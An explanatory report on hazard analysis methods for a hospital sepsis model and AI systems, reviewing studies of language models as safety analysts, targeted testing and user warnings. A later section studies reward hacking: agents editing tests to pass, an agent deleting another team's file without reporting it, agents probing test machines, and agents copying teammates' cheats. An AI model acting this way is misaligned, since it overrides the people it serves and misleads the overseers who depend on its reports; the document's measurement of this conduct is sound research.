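Färlin-Helin and colleagues conclude that FMEA suits a children's hospital. Their study shows that busy staff can use the method with guidance, but the guide was the lead researcher, who worked in the department and attended every meeting. The study had no comparison group, and the paper does not report whether staff carried out the 52 actions or whether care became safer. The researchers say that studies of FMEA in hospitals seldom report a reduction in failures.

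These studies mostly concern the first step from awareness to reliability, which is finding the hazard. If teams find a third of the failures in each process they analyse, and 8 in 19 proposed analyses take place, only about 14 per cent of the failures in the processes proposed for analysis are listed. This estimate combines figures from different hospitals, and some of the abandoned analyses may have been unnecessary. But it suggests that a hospital could gain as much by giving staff time for analysis as by choosing a better method.

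### The missing experiments on AI systems

There appears to be no comparable experiment in which independent teams of people analyse the same learned model and researchers compare their lists. The closest is the text-to-image study by Rismani and colleagues, which includes three analyses with FMEA and three with STPA. The same researcher led all six using the same material, so what she learned from one method could have influenced her results with the other.

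*STPA for Learning-Enabled Systems* (2023) compares ordinary STPA with DeepSTPA, an extended version that also covers the development process and the inner functions of a learned model. DeepSTPA identified more hazards but took longer. DeepSTPA's developers made the comparison themselves and call the result unsurprising, since their version includes more control actions to examine.

In *Farsight* (2024), participants listed possible harms from a maths tutor based on a language model, and seven people with experience in responsible AI rated the lists. Four of the raters had co-written the paper. The study tested a tool that uses AI to suggest harms, not a method such as FMEA or STPA.

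Other work relies on interviews. *Exploring Opportunities in Usable Hazard Analysis Processes for AI Engineering* (2022) draws on eight half-hour conversations with practitioners and teachers, and *From plane crashes to algorithmic harm* (2022) reports what machine-learning practitioners thought of FMEA and STPA. Interviews can show why people find a method difficult, but they don't measure how many hazards people would miss when using it.

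*Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (2025) cites a more practical result from Google. Two engineers worked part-time for five months on an STPA of service reliability and found defects whose earlier discovery "would likely have prevented at least 4 major incidents". Preventing those incidents would justify the time spent, but this judgement was made in hindsight, and no second team used another method for comparison. The pilot also examined the reliability of a service, not the behaviour of a learned model.

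The hospital results may not carry over to AI systems. Staff can watch each step in the use of an antibiotic, but they cannot see from the ward that a training set contains too few chemotherapy patients. People who analyse learned models may therefore miss even more, at least if nobody on the team knows how developers collected the data.

Researchers could test this fairly easily by planting 20 faults in a copy of the sepsis system, such as a switch in units and an alert that stays muted too long. They could then give the copy to a dozen teams, half using FMEA and half using STPA. The share of planted faults each team found would measure its true recall, though only for the kinds of fault the researchers had thought to plant.

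## Experiments with language models as analysts

Staff at the Finnish hospital dropped seven proposed analyses for lack of time. A language model can draft a long list of hazards in minutes, so developers have a reason to give it some of the work.

In *From Hazard Identification to Controller Design*, Hong, Timperley and Kästner (2025) led OpenAI's GPT-4o through a modified version of STPA to analyze an assistant that recommends hiking trails. They started with 20 stakeholder groups, such as hikers and local businesses, and identified 145 losses and 1,159 hazards. The model covered all the losses in a few minutes for less than two dollars. It then helped merge the hazards into 50, with a person deciding how finely to divide them. One was that the assistant might recommend trails in ecologically sensitive areas or during hazardous conditions. Hong and colleagues write that they would not have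 anticipated many such hazards without a systematic analysis.

The exercise also improved their plan for monitoring the assistant, which was at first a dashboard with automatic alerts. Working through STPA's categories, they noticed that nobody was assigned to check the dashboard, and that an operator might stop reading the alerts after too many false ones. They added a procedure for removing false alerts and a monthly check-in with the operator.

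The demonstration does not measure how good the list was. No safety expert analysed the same assistant separately, so what the model missed is unknown, and nobody counted how many of the 1,159 hazards were real. The two-dollar cost also excludes people's time. At one minute per hazard, reading the full list would take more than 19 hours. Even the merged list has five times the maximum of ten hazards that Leveson and Thomas recommend, and some entries, such as the lack of a central dashboard, describe missing safeguards rather than hazards.

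Hong and colleagues then designed safeguards for three of the 50 hazards, those concerning personalisation, monitoring and users' consent. They did not design any for the hazard most likely to kill a hiker, which is that the system recommends trails in dangerous conditions. They chose the three to illustrate the method, but a busy team could easily make the same choice on a real project. They acknowledge that the analysis can quickly become unmanageable.

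### Early tests of accuracy

Diemert and Weber (2023), in *Can Large Language Models assist in Hazard Analysis?*, tested whether an early version of ChatGPT could correctly answer 78 questions about a water heater. A typical question was whether opening the inflow valve too early could make the water dangerously hot. The two researchers, both experienced with STPA, marked every word of the answers. They found something correct and useful in 64 per cent of the answers and something incorrect in 59 per cent. The share of incorrect words rose from about 11 per cent for the simplest version of the heater to 36 per cent for the most complex. One answer stated that the inflow valve has no effect on the temperature of the water leaving the tank, which ignores the cooling effect of the incoming water.

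*Using ChatGPT for STPA* (2024) describes a simpler trial. The user uploaded the *STPA Handbook* and asked for the losses and hazards of a telecommunications satellite. ChatGPT listed "Thermal Control System Malfunction" and many similar entries, none of which met the Handbook's definition of a hazard. This is the same mistake as "brake failure", where a possible cause is listed as a hazard, and ChatGPT made it even though it had been given the Handbook's instructions.

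Charalampidou, Zeleskidis and Dokas tested ChatGPT-4 on STPA in 2024 and found about half of its output correct, according to *An LLM-Integrated Framework for Completion, Management, and Tracing of STPA* (Raeisdanaei, Kim and colleagues, 2025). Raeisdanaei and colleagues got better results from GPT-4o by giving it a diagram of the whole control structure for an aircraft's wheel brakes. People familiar with STPA rated 39 of the 50 unsafe control actions GPT-4o identified, and 49 of its 50 loss scenarios, as correct and useful.

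The score for loss scenarios is too high. The prompt also listed hazards from other systems, including a satellite and a nuclear plant, and 22 of the 50 scenarios were linked to these. In one, a communication error stops a satellite from collecting scientific data. The raters accepted all 22, although the paper defines a scenario as incorrect if it does not relate to the system being analyzed. Counting them as incorrect would reduce the score to 27 out of 50. The brake example comes from the *STPA Handbook*, which may have been in the model's training data.

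Kaya, Bovell and Sujan (2025), in *Large language models powered system safety assessment*, had ChatGPT and Google's Gemini carry out STPA without human help. They found weaknesses in both, though ChatGPT's answers were generally more comprehensive.

Process industries such as chemicals often use a different method, the hazard and operability study (HAZOP). A team goes through the plant point by point and combines guide words, such as "no", "more" and "reverse", with quantities such as flow and pressure. For "reverse flow", the team asks what could push the liquid backwards, what would happen next, and what would prevent it. On the ward, applying "no" to a creatinine result would lead the team to consider a missed blood test, the kind of omission the radiotherapy and antibiotic teams overlooked.

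Lee, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Can large language models automate the HAZOP process without human intervention?*, gave four models the same diagram of a plant's pipes and instruments and had each fill in the entire worksheet. All four scored above 86 per cent for similarity to a worksheet prepared by experts, but only 19 to 37 per cent of their scenarios were valid. A sentence can closely resemble a correct one and still be wrong. "The valve sticks open and the pressure rises" differs by one word from "the valve sticks closed and the pressure rises", but perhaps only one can happen in a given pipe.

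The cheapest model cost about one cent per worksheet, but a person would have to find and reject roughly two-thirds to four-fifths of the scenarios. Most of the suggested safeguards were procedures. The experts' worksheet is also an imperfect standard for comparison, since *A novel knowledge graph development for industry design* (2021) notes that different expert teams produce different HAZOP reports for the same process.

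These results are best read as a record of what older models could do. Even the HAZOP study, published in February 2026, used models such as GPT-4o that were already old by then.

### Rating the hazards

A much larger test from September 2026 used newer models. For *SAFARI*, Wu, Wang and colleagues (2026) collected 3,000 cases from real HARA workshops in the car industry, where certified engineers had rated each hazard's severity, exposure and controllability. Every case involved the same malfunction, in which a car produces unrequested drive force, but the road, weather, speeds and people nearby differed. Nine models, including GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.5 Flash and DeepSeek-V4-Pro, had to describe and then rate the hazard in 1,000 of the cases.

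The models almost always identified who was at risk. Their descriptions of the hazardous event were plausible but often left out details that affect how dangerous it is. For example, the engineers described a car that accelerates on a downhill road and hits a vehicle 33 metres ahead, while one model wrote that the car accelerates on a straight road and hits the vehicle in front.

Wu and colleagues conclude that the models generally did well at describing events, but the best score for getting an event's causes and circumstances right was only 0.2 on a scale from 0 to 1. Another language model did the grading, and its scores agreed closely with those of certified engineers on a sample of 180 outputs. The low score may be partly unfair, because the input the paper prints for the downhill example does not mention a slope, so the model may have had no way to know about it.

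The main result concerns the integrity levels, which ran from ordinary quality management (QM) through A and B to C in this data. Wu and colleagues scored the models with a measure called macro-F1. For one level, precision is the share of the model's answers at that level that are right. F1 combines precision with recall:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Suppose the data contain 10 level C hazards, and a model assigns level C to 20 hazards, 5 of them correctly. Precision is 5/20 = 0.25 and recall is 5/10 = 0.5, so F1 is 0.33. Macro-F1 is the plain average of the F1 scores for all the levels, so a rare level counts as much as a common one.

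The best macro-F1 for integrity levels was 0.261, from GPT-5.5, which chose the right level in 41.5 per cent of cases. That is barely above 0.25, the most a program could score by always choosing the same one of the four levels. For example, if 70 per cent of hazards were QM, a program that always answered QM would be right 70 per cent of the time, but its F1 would be 0.82 for QM and zero for A, B and C, for an average of 0.21. A few simple rules, such as giving the highest severity whenever a pedestrian or cyclist is involved, scored 0.171 and beat 5 of the 18 combinations of model and prompt.

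Each model answered two kinds of prompt. Both contained the same three solved examples, and one also included an instruction to write out the reasoning before answering. This step-by-step prompting often helps with mathematics, but here it made the most dangerous error much more common.

| | Examples only | Examples and written reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Hazards at levels A to C that the nine models rated QM | 14.9% | 41.0% |
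| Hazards at level C that the nine models rated QM | 10.8% | 39.2% |
| GPT-5.5's macro-F1 for severity | 0.514 | 0.245 |
| GPT-5.5's macro-F1 for controllability | 0.216 | 0.058 |
| GPT-5.5's macro-F1 for integrity level | 0.261 | 0.122 |

Out of 1,000 hazards that needed special safety measures, the models would dismiss 149 with the first prompt and 410 with the second. A team that tracked only the share of correct answers could easily overlook this. For one of the Qwen models, that share rose from 24 to 53 per cent with written reasoning. Some of the gain may come from the model answering QM more often in a dataset where QM is common.

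Much of the trouble came from rating controllability. In one case, a pedestrian or cyclist was crossing 33 metres ahead of a car that was already slowing from 40 kilometres per hour. The engineers judged that nearly any driver could avoid a collision, so they rated controllability as class 1. A model rated it as class 3, which raised the total of the three classes from 8 to 10 and the level from B to D. That error would waste effort, but a wrong QM rating could leave a dangerous fault without a safeguard.

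The engineers' ratings are not perfect. Two reviewers agreed on about 90 per cent of them before a senior engineer settled the differences, but they were checking existing ratings and might have agreed less if each had rated the cases from scratch. Because all 3,000 cases share one malfunction, the scores may not carry over to other faults, let alone to a hospital. Stronger models have also appeared since the test. For now, the hospital would have better reason to ask a model to suggest hazards than to let it decide which ones to ignore.

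### Reading the machine's list first

Even a model that only suggests hazards could do harm if its list changes how people search. In *The Competence Shadow*, Siddique (2026) argues that an engineer who starts from a model's list becomes worse at finding the hazards it leaves out.

The model's list frames the problem, so the engineer looks for more hazards of the same kind. For a robot that cares for elderly people, a model might list collisions and mechanical faults, and the engineer may then fail to consider a resident with dementia who cannot understand a warning. Checking the listed items also takes time the engineer could have spent looking for new ones. An engineer who does think of a new hazard may doubt it because it is not on the list. Managers who see a draft appear in minutes may also shorten the schedule. The warfarin study found a similar effect without any AI. Both groups worked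 from the same diagram and overlooked much of what lay outside it.

Siddique turns this argument into a calculation. Suppose a system has 100 hazards, of which an engineer working alone would find 85 and a model would find 65. If the engineer reads the model's list first, 35 hazards are left to find. Siddique assumes that the list leaves 80 per cent of possible hazards in view, that the engineer spends 30 per cent of the effort on new ones and keeps 70 per cent of those found, and that only 60 per cent of the usual time is available. The number of extra hazards the engineer finds is:

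35 × 0.85 × 0.8 × 0.3 × 0.7 × 0.6 ≈ 3

The total is 68, which is 17 fewer than the engineer would have found without the model.

If the engineer writes a list first and then asks the model for gaps, the 85 hazards stay on the list. The model could find 65 per cent of the remaining 15, but Siddique assumes that seeing the engineer's list cuts the model's finds to 70 per cent of what they would otherwise be, and that the engineer accepts 70 per cent of its good suggestions. This adds 15 × 0.65 × 0.7 × 0.7 ≈ 5 hazards, for a total of 90.

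The engineer and the model could also work separately and merge their lists. If their misses are independent, the model misses about 5 of the 15 hazards that the engineer misses (15 × 0.35), so the merged list has 95. Siddique's lower figure of 88 allows for shared blind spots but assumes three engineers instead of one. With one engineer, the same formula gives 84, which cannot be right because the merged list includes all 85 hazards that the engineer finds alone.

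All of these percentages are Siddique's estimates, and the paper states that nobody has measured the effects in safety engineering. Siddique says the conclusions hold across a wide range of values, but the ranking of the methods changes if the engineer or the model performs differently. The table holds the estimated effects of reading order constant and varies only what the engineer and the model would each find alone.

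| Hazards found out of 100 | Engineer 85, model 65 | Engineer 85, model 95 | Engineer 34, model 65 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Engineer alone | 85 | 85 | 34 |
| Machine's list first | 68 | 95 | 66 |
| Engineer's list first | 90 | 92 | 55 |
| Separate lists, unrelated misses | 95 | 99 | 77 |

The 34 in the last column is the estimated share of failures that each antibiotic team found, far below Siddique's 85. At that level, reading the machine's list first nearly doubles what the engineer finds and works better than starting with the engineer's list. It does the same when the model is very good. Separate lists do best in every column, but their true advantage would be smaller the more people and models overlook the same things.

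Siddique also calculates what share of hazards a model must find before an engineer can read its list first without harm. The paper gives 74 per cent, but its formula yields 84 per cent. At 74 per cent, the engineer and model together would find only 76 hazards.

Two of the assumptions skew the formula's result in opposite directions. An engineer who spends 30 per cent of the usual effort on searching probably finds more than 30 per cent of the usual hazards, because the engineer finds the obvious ones first. But the formula has no penalty for false entries, and most of the models' scenarios in the HAZOP study were invalid. Sorting those out would leave even less time for the search.

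### Evidence on the order of work

Siddique cites a field experiment by Dell'Acqua and colleagues with 758 consultants. On a task beyond the AI's abilities, those who used it did 19 percentage points worse. This is good evidence that people can rely too much on a model's answer, but the consultants were not looking for hazards.

*Safety Analysis in the Era of Large Language Models* (2023), by Qi, Zhao and colleagues, comes closer. They used ChatGPT for an STPA of automatic emergency brakes and of a system that manages electricity demand, and compared the results with published analyses by human experts. They tried three ways of working with ChatGPT, from a single short instruction to repeated exchanges in both directions. ChatGPT alone was inadequate, but the versions with more exchange seemed able to outperform experts working alone. This supports Siddique's broader point that the arrangement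 matters. But the versions differed in how often and in which direction people and ChatGPT communicated, so comparing them does not isolate the effect of reading a machine's list first.

Much of the research focuses on what models can produce. *From Safety Documentation to Safety Knowledge Support* (Gangopadhyay, Adler and colleagues, 2026) reviews 90 papers on language models in safety engineering. It reports that models repeatedly missed rare hazards and produced generic or duplicate entries, and that most tests used small or public examples. It also finds that researchers usually include a human expert but do not always define the expert's role.

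The experiment with planted faults described earlier could settle the matter. Researchers would first run a model on the altered sepsis system and note which faults it missed, then show the model's list to half of the teams at the start. If the teams without the list found 50 per cent of the faults the model had missed, and the teams with it found 5 per cent, the list would have cut their success to a tenth, which is the size of effect Siddique assumes. If the teams with the list found 45 per cent, the worry would look minor.

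In the meantime, the hospital's staff could list the hazards they can think of before anyone opens the model's list. They could also record in the hazard log whether a person or the model first proposed each entry. Siddique points out that two FMEA tables can look identical even if people produced one by searching thoroughly and the other by only editing a machine's draft.

### Hazards of the analysis tool

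A tool that drafts safety analyses can itself contribute to harm, for example by citing a standard that does not exist. Tetteh, Shrestha and colleagues (2026), in *Who Analyses the Analyser?*, therefore applied STPA to their own tool. The controllers included the language model, the software checks on its output, a step that compares several models, and the engineer in charge. The unsafe control actions included issuing a report with unresolved errors and following instructions hidden in a system description.

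This analysis led to 29 written principles for the tool. Twenty-one cover the content of an analysis, and one of these is that every safety requirement must have a testable condition. The other eight cover the system around the model, such as keeping a record of every request.

Tetteh and colleagues tested the principles with 20 requests designed to provoke bad behaviour, such as inventing a citation, and scored each answer from 0 to 2. The average score rose from 1.03 with no principles to 1.85 with the 21 principles about content, while a general instruction to be helpful, harmless and honest made almost no difference. Specific instructions evidently work better than general ones. But the researchers wrote both the principles and the scoring rules, and no independent safety engineers have scored the answers.

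The paper also reports that two strong models recovered all eight principles about the tool's machinery when analysing it, though the prompt contained those principles. In a fairer test, three runs with no principles in the prompt, a weaker pair of models still raised an average of 4.7 of the eight, as judged by a keyword search. An earlier run had suggested that more principles led to better coverage, but the paper acknowledges that this result disappeared when the test was repeated under controlled settings.

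The number of unsafe control actions listed varied widely between models. Given the same instructions and the same three systems (emergency brakes, an infusion pump and a drone's landing controller), one model listed an average of 45 per system and another listed 183. Nobody checked how many of the extra entries were useful.

The tool prevents the model from skipping any of STPA's four categories without explanation. For every command in the control structure, it creates a slot for each category, and the model must either fill the slot or explain why the category does not apply. However, the model also draws up the control structure. If it left out the hospital's laboratory, the tool would create no slots for the laboratory's commands, and the finished table would look complete even though it omitted the change of units.

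## Experiments on targeted tests and written warnings

Once a failure mode is in the hazard log, the data team can write a test for it and try to repair the model, or write a warning for people who rely on the model. Researchers have run experiments on both approaches, but they have mostly measured results in short sessions rather than in daily use.

### From a list of capabilities to a set of tests

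Developers cannot tell from an overall accuracy figure which kinds of input a model gets wrong. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Ribeiro, Wu and colleagues (2020) introduced CheckList, a method that tests capabilities separately. The tester draws a grid whose rows are capabilities that language software needs, such as handling negation, handling typing errors and recognising names. The columns are three types of test, and the tester tries to think of at least one test for each cell. The same types of test would suit the sepsis model.

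| Type of test | Software that rates opinions as positive or negative | Sepsis model |
|---|---|---|
| Minimum functionality: a simple case with a known answer | "I didn't love the food" is negative | An invented patient with textbook signs of sepsis sets off an alert |
| Invariance: a change that should make no difference | Replacing "Cuba" with "Canada" leaves the rating alone | The same creatinine level gives the same score in either unit |
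| Directional expectation: a change that should push the result one way | Adding "You are lame" does not make the rating more positive | A dangerous fall in blood pressure does not lower the score |

A template turns one idea into many test cases. Combining 5 ways of saying "didn't", 10 verbs like "love" and 20 nouns like "food" gives 1,000 sentences. The software then reports the share the model gets wrong.

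Invariance and directional tests don't need a correct answer for each case, because they only compare the model's outputs before and after a change to the input. That would help the hospital, whose old records label patients with unrecognised sepsis as healthy. But the expected effect of the change still has to be right. A rule that a higher temperature never lowers the score would be wrong, because an abnormally low temperature can also be a sign of sepsis.

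Ribeiro and colleagues tried the method on commercial products from Microsoft, Google and Amazon and on two research models. Google's product changed its rating in 20.8 per cent of cases when only a place name changed. BERT, an early language model, was 91.5 per cent accurate on benchmark sentences that contained a negation, but it failed on 84.8 per cent of simple sentences such as "I thought the plane would be awful, but it wasn't." All these models are long out of date, but BERT's good benchmark score hid failures that a targeted test found, just as the sepsis model's good average hid its poor results for chemotherapy patients.

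### Does the list help testers?

Ribeiro and colleagues recruited 18 people with experience in language software and split them into three groups of six. Each person had two hours, including instructions, to test a version of BERT that judged whether two questions from the website Quora meant the same thing. One group worked without help, the second received short descriptions of the capabilities, and the third received both the descriptions and the template tool.

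| Average per person | No help | List of capabilities | List and templates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tests written | 5.8 | 10.2 | 13.5 |
| Cases per test | 7.3 | 5.0 | 198 |
| Capabilities tested | 3.2 | 7.5 | 7.8 |
| Bugs worth fixing | 2.2 | 5.5 | 6.2 |

The list accounts for 3.3 of the 4 extra bugs. The templates produced about 40 times as many cases per test but added only 0.7 of a bug, a difference that could easily be chance in groups of six. Testers with the list also found more bugs per test (0.54, compared with 0.38 for those without help), so they were not just writing more tests. Testing the right condition matters more than the number of cases, which agrees with the earlier calculation about the heart drug. However, Ribeiro and colleagues report that people without templates sometimes tested the right idea, such as negation, but missed the bug because their few examples were too alike.

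The bug count is less reliable than it looks. It counts each test whose failures its own author rated at least 3 out of 5 for severity, so two tests that expose the same weakness count as two bugs. A separate person who rated the bugs again reached nearly identical totals, which makes it unlikely that the testers were inflating their own finds.

The study is also relevant to Siddique's worry that people who read a list first will stop looking beyond it. Together, the testers with the list reproduced almost all of the researchers' own simple tests for this task and added some that the researchers had not thought of. This may be because CheckList names broad categories and leaves testers to invent the failures, whereas a language model's draft gives people hazards that are already written out. If so, a hospital would do better to give its analysts a list of guide words than a completed table.

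### From a bug to a repair

Ribeiro and colleagues also spent about five hours with the Microsoft team whose product they had tested. The team already had its own benchmarks for problems such as negation, and customers had been reporting bugs for years. But the team came up with roughly 30 tests, ran about 20 of them and found many bugs it had not known about. It planned to fix them in the next version of the model.

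The study ends there, without showing that the next version is better. That would require a retest on new cases, because a model can learn to pass a test without learning the skill. Suppose a model fails on half of all sentences with a negation. Its developers train it on 1,000 sentences from one template, and its failure rate on that template drops to 2 per cent. On other phrasings, such as "The food was anything but good", it still fails 40 per cent of the time. A retest using only the template would make the problem look almost solved, although the model still makes four-fifths as many errors on other phrasings as it did before.

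The hospital makes the same mistake if it adds chemotherapy patients to the training records and then tests on others from the same cancer centre. It should hold back records from a different centre and test on them only after the repair is finished. It also has to rerun the old tests on patients who aren't having chemotherapy.

### Measuring one named failure

Much of the recent work on targeted testing concerns reward hacking, in which an AI system passes the check on a task without achieving the task's purpose. For example, a coding agent (a language model that uses software tools to carry out tasks) might edit the test program so that it always reports success. Reward hacking makes AI systems less reliable, and it also makes other tests less accurate because an agent that cheats appears more capable than it is.

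In December 2026 the security company Gray Swan published its *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which includes a measure of reward hacking for 20 models. The score is the share of runs in which an agent cheated on ordinary tasks, averaged over 25 scenarios. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, describes one scenario in which an agent is asked to free up space in shared file storage. The agent deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using, then finished without reporting the deletion.

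| Model | Developer | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google | 8.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Anthropic | 14.1% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | SpaceXAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google | 62.8% |

These rates are imprecise. Faisal reports that Claude Opus 5.5 could plausibly cheat in anywhere from 1.2 to 7.8 per cent of runs, so the order of the best few models is uncertain. But the gap between the best and worst models is too large to be explained by chance.

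The tracker's results don't show that the developers with low rates were more aware of reward hacking. The problem has been familiar for years, and presumably every developer on the list knew about it. Google's own models range from 8.0 to 62.8 per cent, which a difference in awareness between companies cannot explain. The models also differ in size, training data and purpose, any of which could affect how often they cheat.

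Anthropic's rate fell from 14.1 per cent with Opus 5 to 4.1 per cent with Opus 5.5. A successful repair would produce a fall like this, but so many other things change between two versions that the fall cannot be credited to any one of them. A developer could isolate the effect of one measure against cheating by training two copies of a model that differ only in that measure and running both on scenarios neither has seen. Gray Swan's test items would suit this comparison because they are kept private.

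The tracker could still lead to improvements later. Zico Kolter, a co-founder of Gray Swan, hopes it will make companies compete on safety as well as capability, according to InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026). Faisal notes that Gray Swan pays for the public tests itself but also sells private ones to developers. The company has a written policy on conflicts of interest.

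Other tests of the same failure give quite different results. In *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, the UK's AI Security Institute reports that it found cheating in every one of its evaluations of what models can do. All five models in its cybersecurity tests tried to get around the rules, according to The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*. For *Reward Hacking Benchmark*, Thaman (2026) gave 13 models long tasks with opportunities to skip a checking step or tamper with the scoring, but at least one model never did either. A cheating rate therefore depends as much on the tasks as on the model, and a developer who quotes one should say which tasks produced it.

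The detected rate of cheating also depends on how thoroughly evaluators check for it. Kouremetis (2026) notes in *Every Model Cheats* that the American standards agency NIST had found cheating in 0.3 per cent of records from Cybench, a set of hacking exercises. Kouremetis's security company, Dreadnode, audited every run of its own experiment and found that 37.1 per cent of successful results involved cheating. The models appeared to pass 41.5 per cent of the exercises but solved only 26.1 per cent without cheating. The runs and models differed, so the two cheating figures are not directly comparable, but a team that relied on the smaller one would have thought the problem minor.

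### Telling a model not to do it

Kouremetis then tested the easiest remedy, writing the known failure into the model's instructions. In the experiment, 22 models attempted 23 tasks under three conditions. In one, the instructions did not mention cheating. In another, they told the model to solve the challenge legitimately and not to search the internet for the answer. The strictest version listed the forbidden behaviours and warned that cheating would mean automatic failure.

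Cheating fell from 33.0 per cent to 8.5 per cent. If these are percentages of all 506 runs in each condition, the number of runs with cheating fell from 167 to 43. The models and tasks stayed the same and only the wording changed, so this is much better evidence of cause and effect than a ranking of different models. Naming a failure can therefore reduce it by about three-quarters, at least on these tasks.

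Eight models still passed some tasks by cheating under the strictest instructions, and four cheated more often than before. Kouremetis calls this a backfire effect, but the evidence for it is weak. The 1,518 runs amount to one per model, task and condition, so each model had only 23 runs under each set of instructions. A model that cheats in 10 per cent of runs regardless of its instructions would show a rise by chance about 40 per cent of the time.

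More worryingly, cheating shifted from searching the web towards probing the computers that ran the test. A written rule may therefore push a model from the behaviour developers had in mind towards one they had thought about less. The forum post *Quickly assessing reward hacking like behavior in LLMs* adds that small changes of wording considerably altered the behaviour of earlier models, and that OpenAI's o3 often cheated even when instructed not to. Developers who find a warning that works should probably test several versions of it before relying on any.

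*Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (Efroni, 2026) examines the same weakness. It plants loopholes in coding tasks so that software can detect when an agent uses one, without a person or another model having to judge. Agents receive instructions with varying amounts of information about the loophole. The experiment can therefore measure separately whether a warning prevents the cheat it describes and whether it also prevents cheats that nobody anticipated, two effects that Kouremetis's totals combine. A warning that prevents only the cheat it describes is useful, but the developer then has to list every possible cheat.

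### When a record of failure teaches the failure

Sharing past failures can make AI agents less careful, although organisations usually assume it makes people more careful. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) ran 17 preregistered experiments with 20,111 agents based on six leading models. The agents shared a record of their teammates' submissions, much as programmers share code.

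Agents that rarely cheated when working alone usually cheated after seeing a teammate's cheat. When the record showed that the cheat had been accepted, 94 per cent of the teammates who saw it cheated too. To measure how much a warning helped, Vaid changed only the label on the cheat. Nearly every agent copied the cheat when it was labelled "accepted", and most still copied it when it was labelled "rejected". In another test, 34 per cent cheated after an AI reviewer had rejected the cheat.

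The habit also carried over to new work. Among agents that had earlier seen an accepted cheat, 70 per cent cheated again when given a new problem and an empty record, compared with 32 per cent of those that had earlier seen an empty record. In networks of 256 agents, the cheating rate was 44 per cent among agents with a cheating neighbour and 2 per cent among the rest.

These results concern a worked example of a cheat labelled as rejected, which is different from a general instruction. Kouremetis's strictest prompt described forbidden behaviour and helped. Vaid's agents could see a solution that worked, and labelling it as rejected did little to discourage them from using it. Repairing the check that an agent fooled is safer than warning agents about the cheat. If the hospital's data team uses agents to update the sepsis model, it would be wise to keep detailed accounts of past cheats in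 a part of the hazard log that the agents cannot read.

### Telling people where a model fails

Warnings for people pose a different difficulty, because the person has to recognise when to overrule the machine and know what to do instead. Cabrera, Perer and Hong tested short statements such as "the model is 20% accurate for this type of instance" in *Improving Human-AI Collaboration With Descriptions of AI Behavior* (2023).

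The researchers recruited 225 people online and divided them at random among three tasks: spotting fake hotel reviews, labelling satellite images and identifying birds. Within each task, 25 people worked without AI, 25 saw an AI's answer, and 25 saw the answer plus warnings about the types of item on which the AI did badly. The AI was simulated, which let the researchers control its errors exactly. Each person judged 30 items.

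| Items | Number | Correct AI answers | Warning shown to the third group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 20 | 19 | No |
| First weak type, such as very short reviews | 5 | 2 | Yes |
| Second weak type, such as reviews full of exclamation marks | 5 | 1 | Yes |

People with warnings did significantly better than people with no AI on reviews (by 6 to 22 percentage points, allowing for chance) and on birds (by 0 to 16 points). On satellite images, no group differed significantly from any other. People with warnings did not do significantly better overall on any of the three tasks than people who saw the AI's answers without warnings, which is the comparison that isolates the warnings' effect. The abstract's claim that behaviour descriptions can increase accuracy needs that qualification.

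The warning helped most clearly with two similar kinds of woodpecker. People who saw only the AI's answer did worse than people with no AI, because they accepted its mistakes. With the warning, people did about as well as those with no AI. This is direct evidence that describing a known limit can counter overreliance, the last row in the hospital's FMEA.

The difference between the tasks makes sense once the value of overruling the AI is written out. For each item where a warning persuades someone to ignore the AI, the average gain is:

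gain = person's own accuracy − AI's accuracy on that type of item

On satellite images, people were right about 90 per cent of the time without help, so the warning probably added little because many would have noticed the AI's mistakes anyway. On reviews, people were right only 56 per cent of the time without help, barely better than chance. Cabrera and colleagues suggest that participants on this task knew the AI was probably wrong but didn't know whether to overrule it.

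That explanation gives the warning slightly too much credit. A review is either truthful or fake, so if the AI is right 20 per cent of the time, the opposite answer is right 80 per cent of the time. Someone who followed the AI on ordinary reviews and reversed its answer on the ten with warnings would have scored 19 + 3 + 4 = 26 out of 30, or 87 per cent. The average in every group stayed below 73 per cent, the score for agreeing with the AI every time. People could have worked out this rule from the figure on the screen, but evidently did not. The wording "The AI is usually wrong here, so choose the other answer" might have worked better.

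Practice may also help. Among people who saw the warnings, accuracy on reviews rose by about 0.6 percentage points with each item, or roughly 18 points from the first item to the last. The researchers had not planned this analysis, so the result is tentative and worth following up.

Warnings could also do harm by making people doubt correct answers. Cabrera and colleagues found that the warnings did not significantly change how much people trusted the AI, how helpful they thought it was, or whether they would use it again. The warnings also did not significantly reduce accuracy on the 20 ordinary items. But with about 22 people per group, the study was too small to rule out a modest effect.

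The formula suggests that a general notice is riskier than a specific one. Suppose a chatbot answers 90 per cent of a user's questions correctly, and the user alone would get 60 per cent right. If a notice that the chatbot "can make mistakes" leads the user to reject answers at random, each rejection lowers the chance of a correct answer by an average of 30 percentage points. On a topic where the chatbot is right only 20 per cent of the time, a rejection raises that chance by 40 points. A notice that appears under every answer cannot help the user tell the two kinds of topic apart, unless it prompts the user to look the answer up.

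For the sepsis model, a message saying "accuracy may vary" would be nearly useless. A better message would appear only for chemotherapy patients, warn the nurse that the patient may have sepsis even without an alert, and advise examining the patient every two hours. Cabrera and colleagues recommend keeping such messages short and actionable, and limiting them to common or serious failures, since people start to ignore messages that appear constantly.

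Cabrera and colleagues favor warning users about failures that are hard to repair, because repairs can take a great deal of new data and practitioners in earlier interviews often fixed one problem only to cause another. A warning is a sensible stopgap, but developers have to update it when the model changes, or users such as nurses will compensate for a weakness that the last update removed.

### Telling developers about the data

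Some failures start in the data, before there is a model to test. In *Datasheets for Datasets*, Gebru, Morgenstern and colleagues (2018) proposed a standard document for each dataset, recording how it was created and what it is suitable for. They reasoned that practitioners often suspect the data when something goes wrong but struggle to find the source of the problem. A datasheet for the sepsis records could record the shortage of cancer patients.

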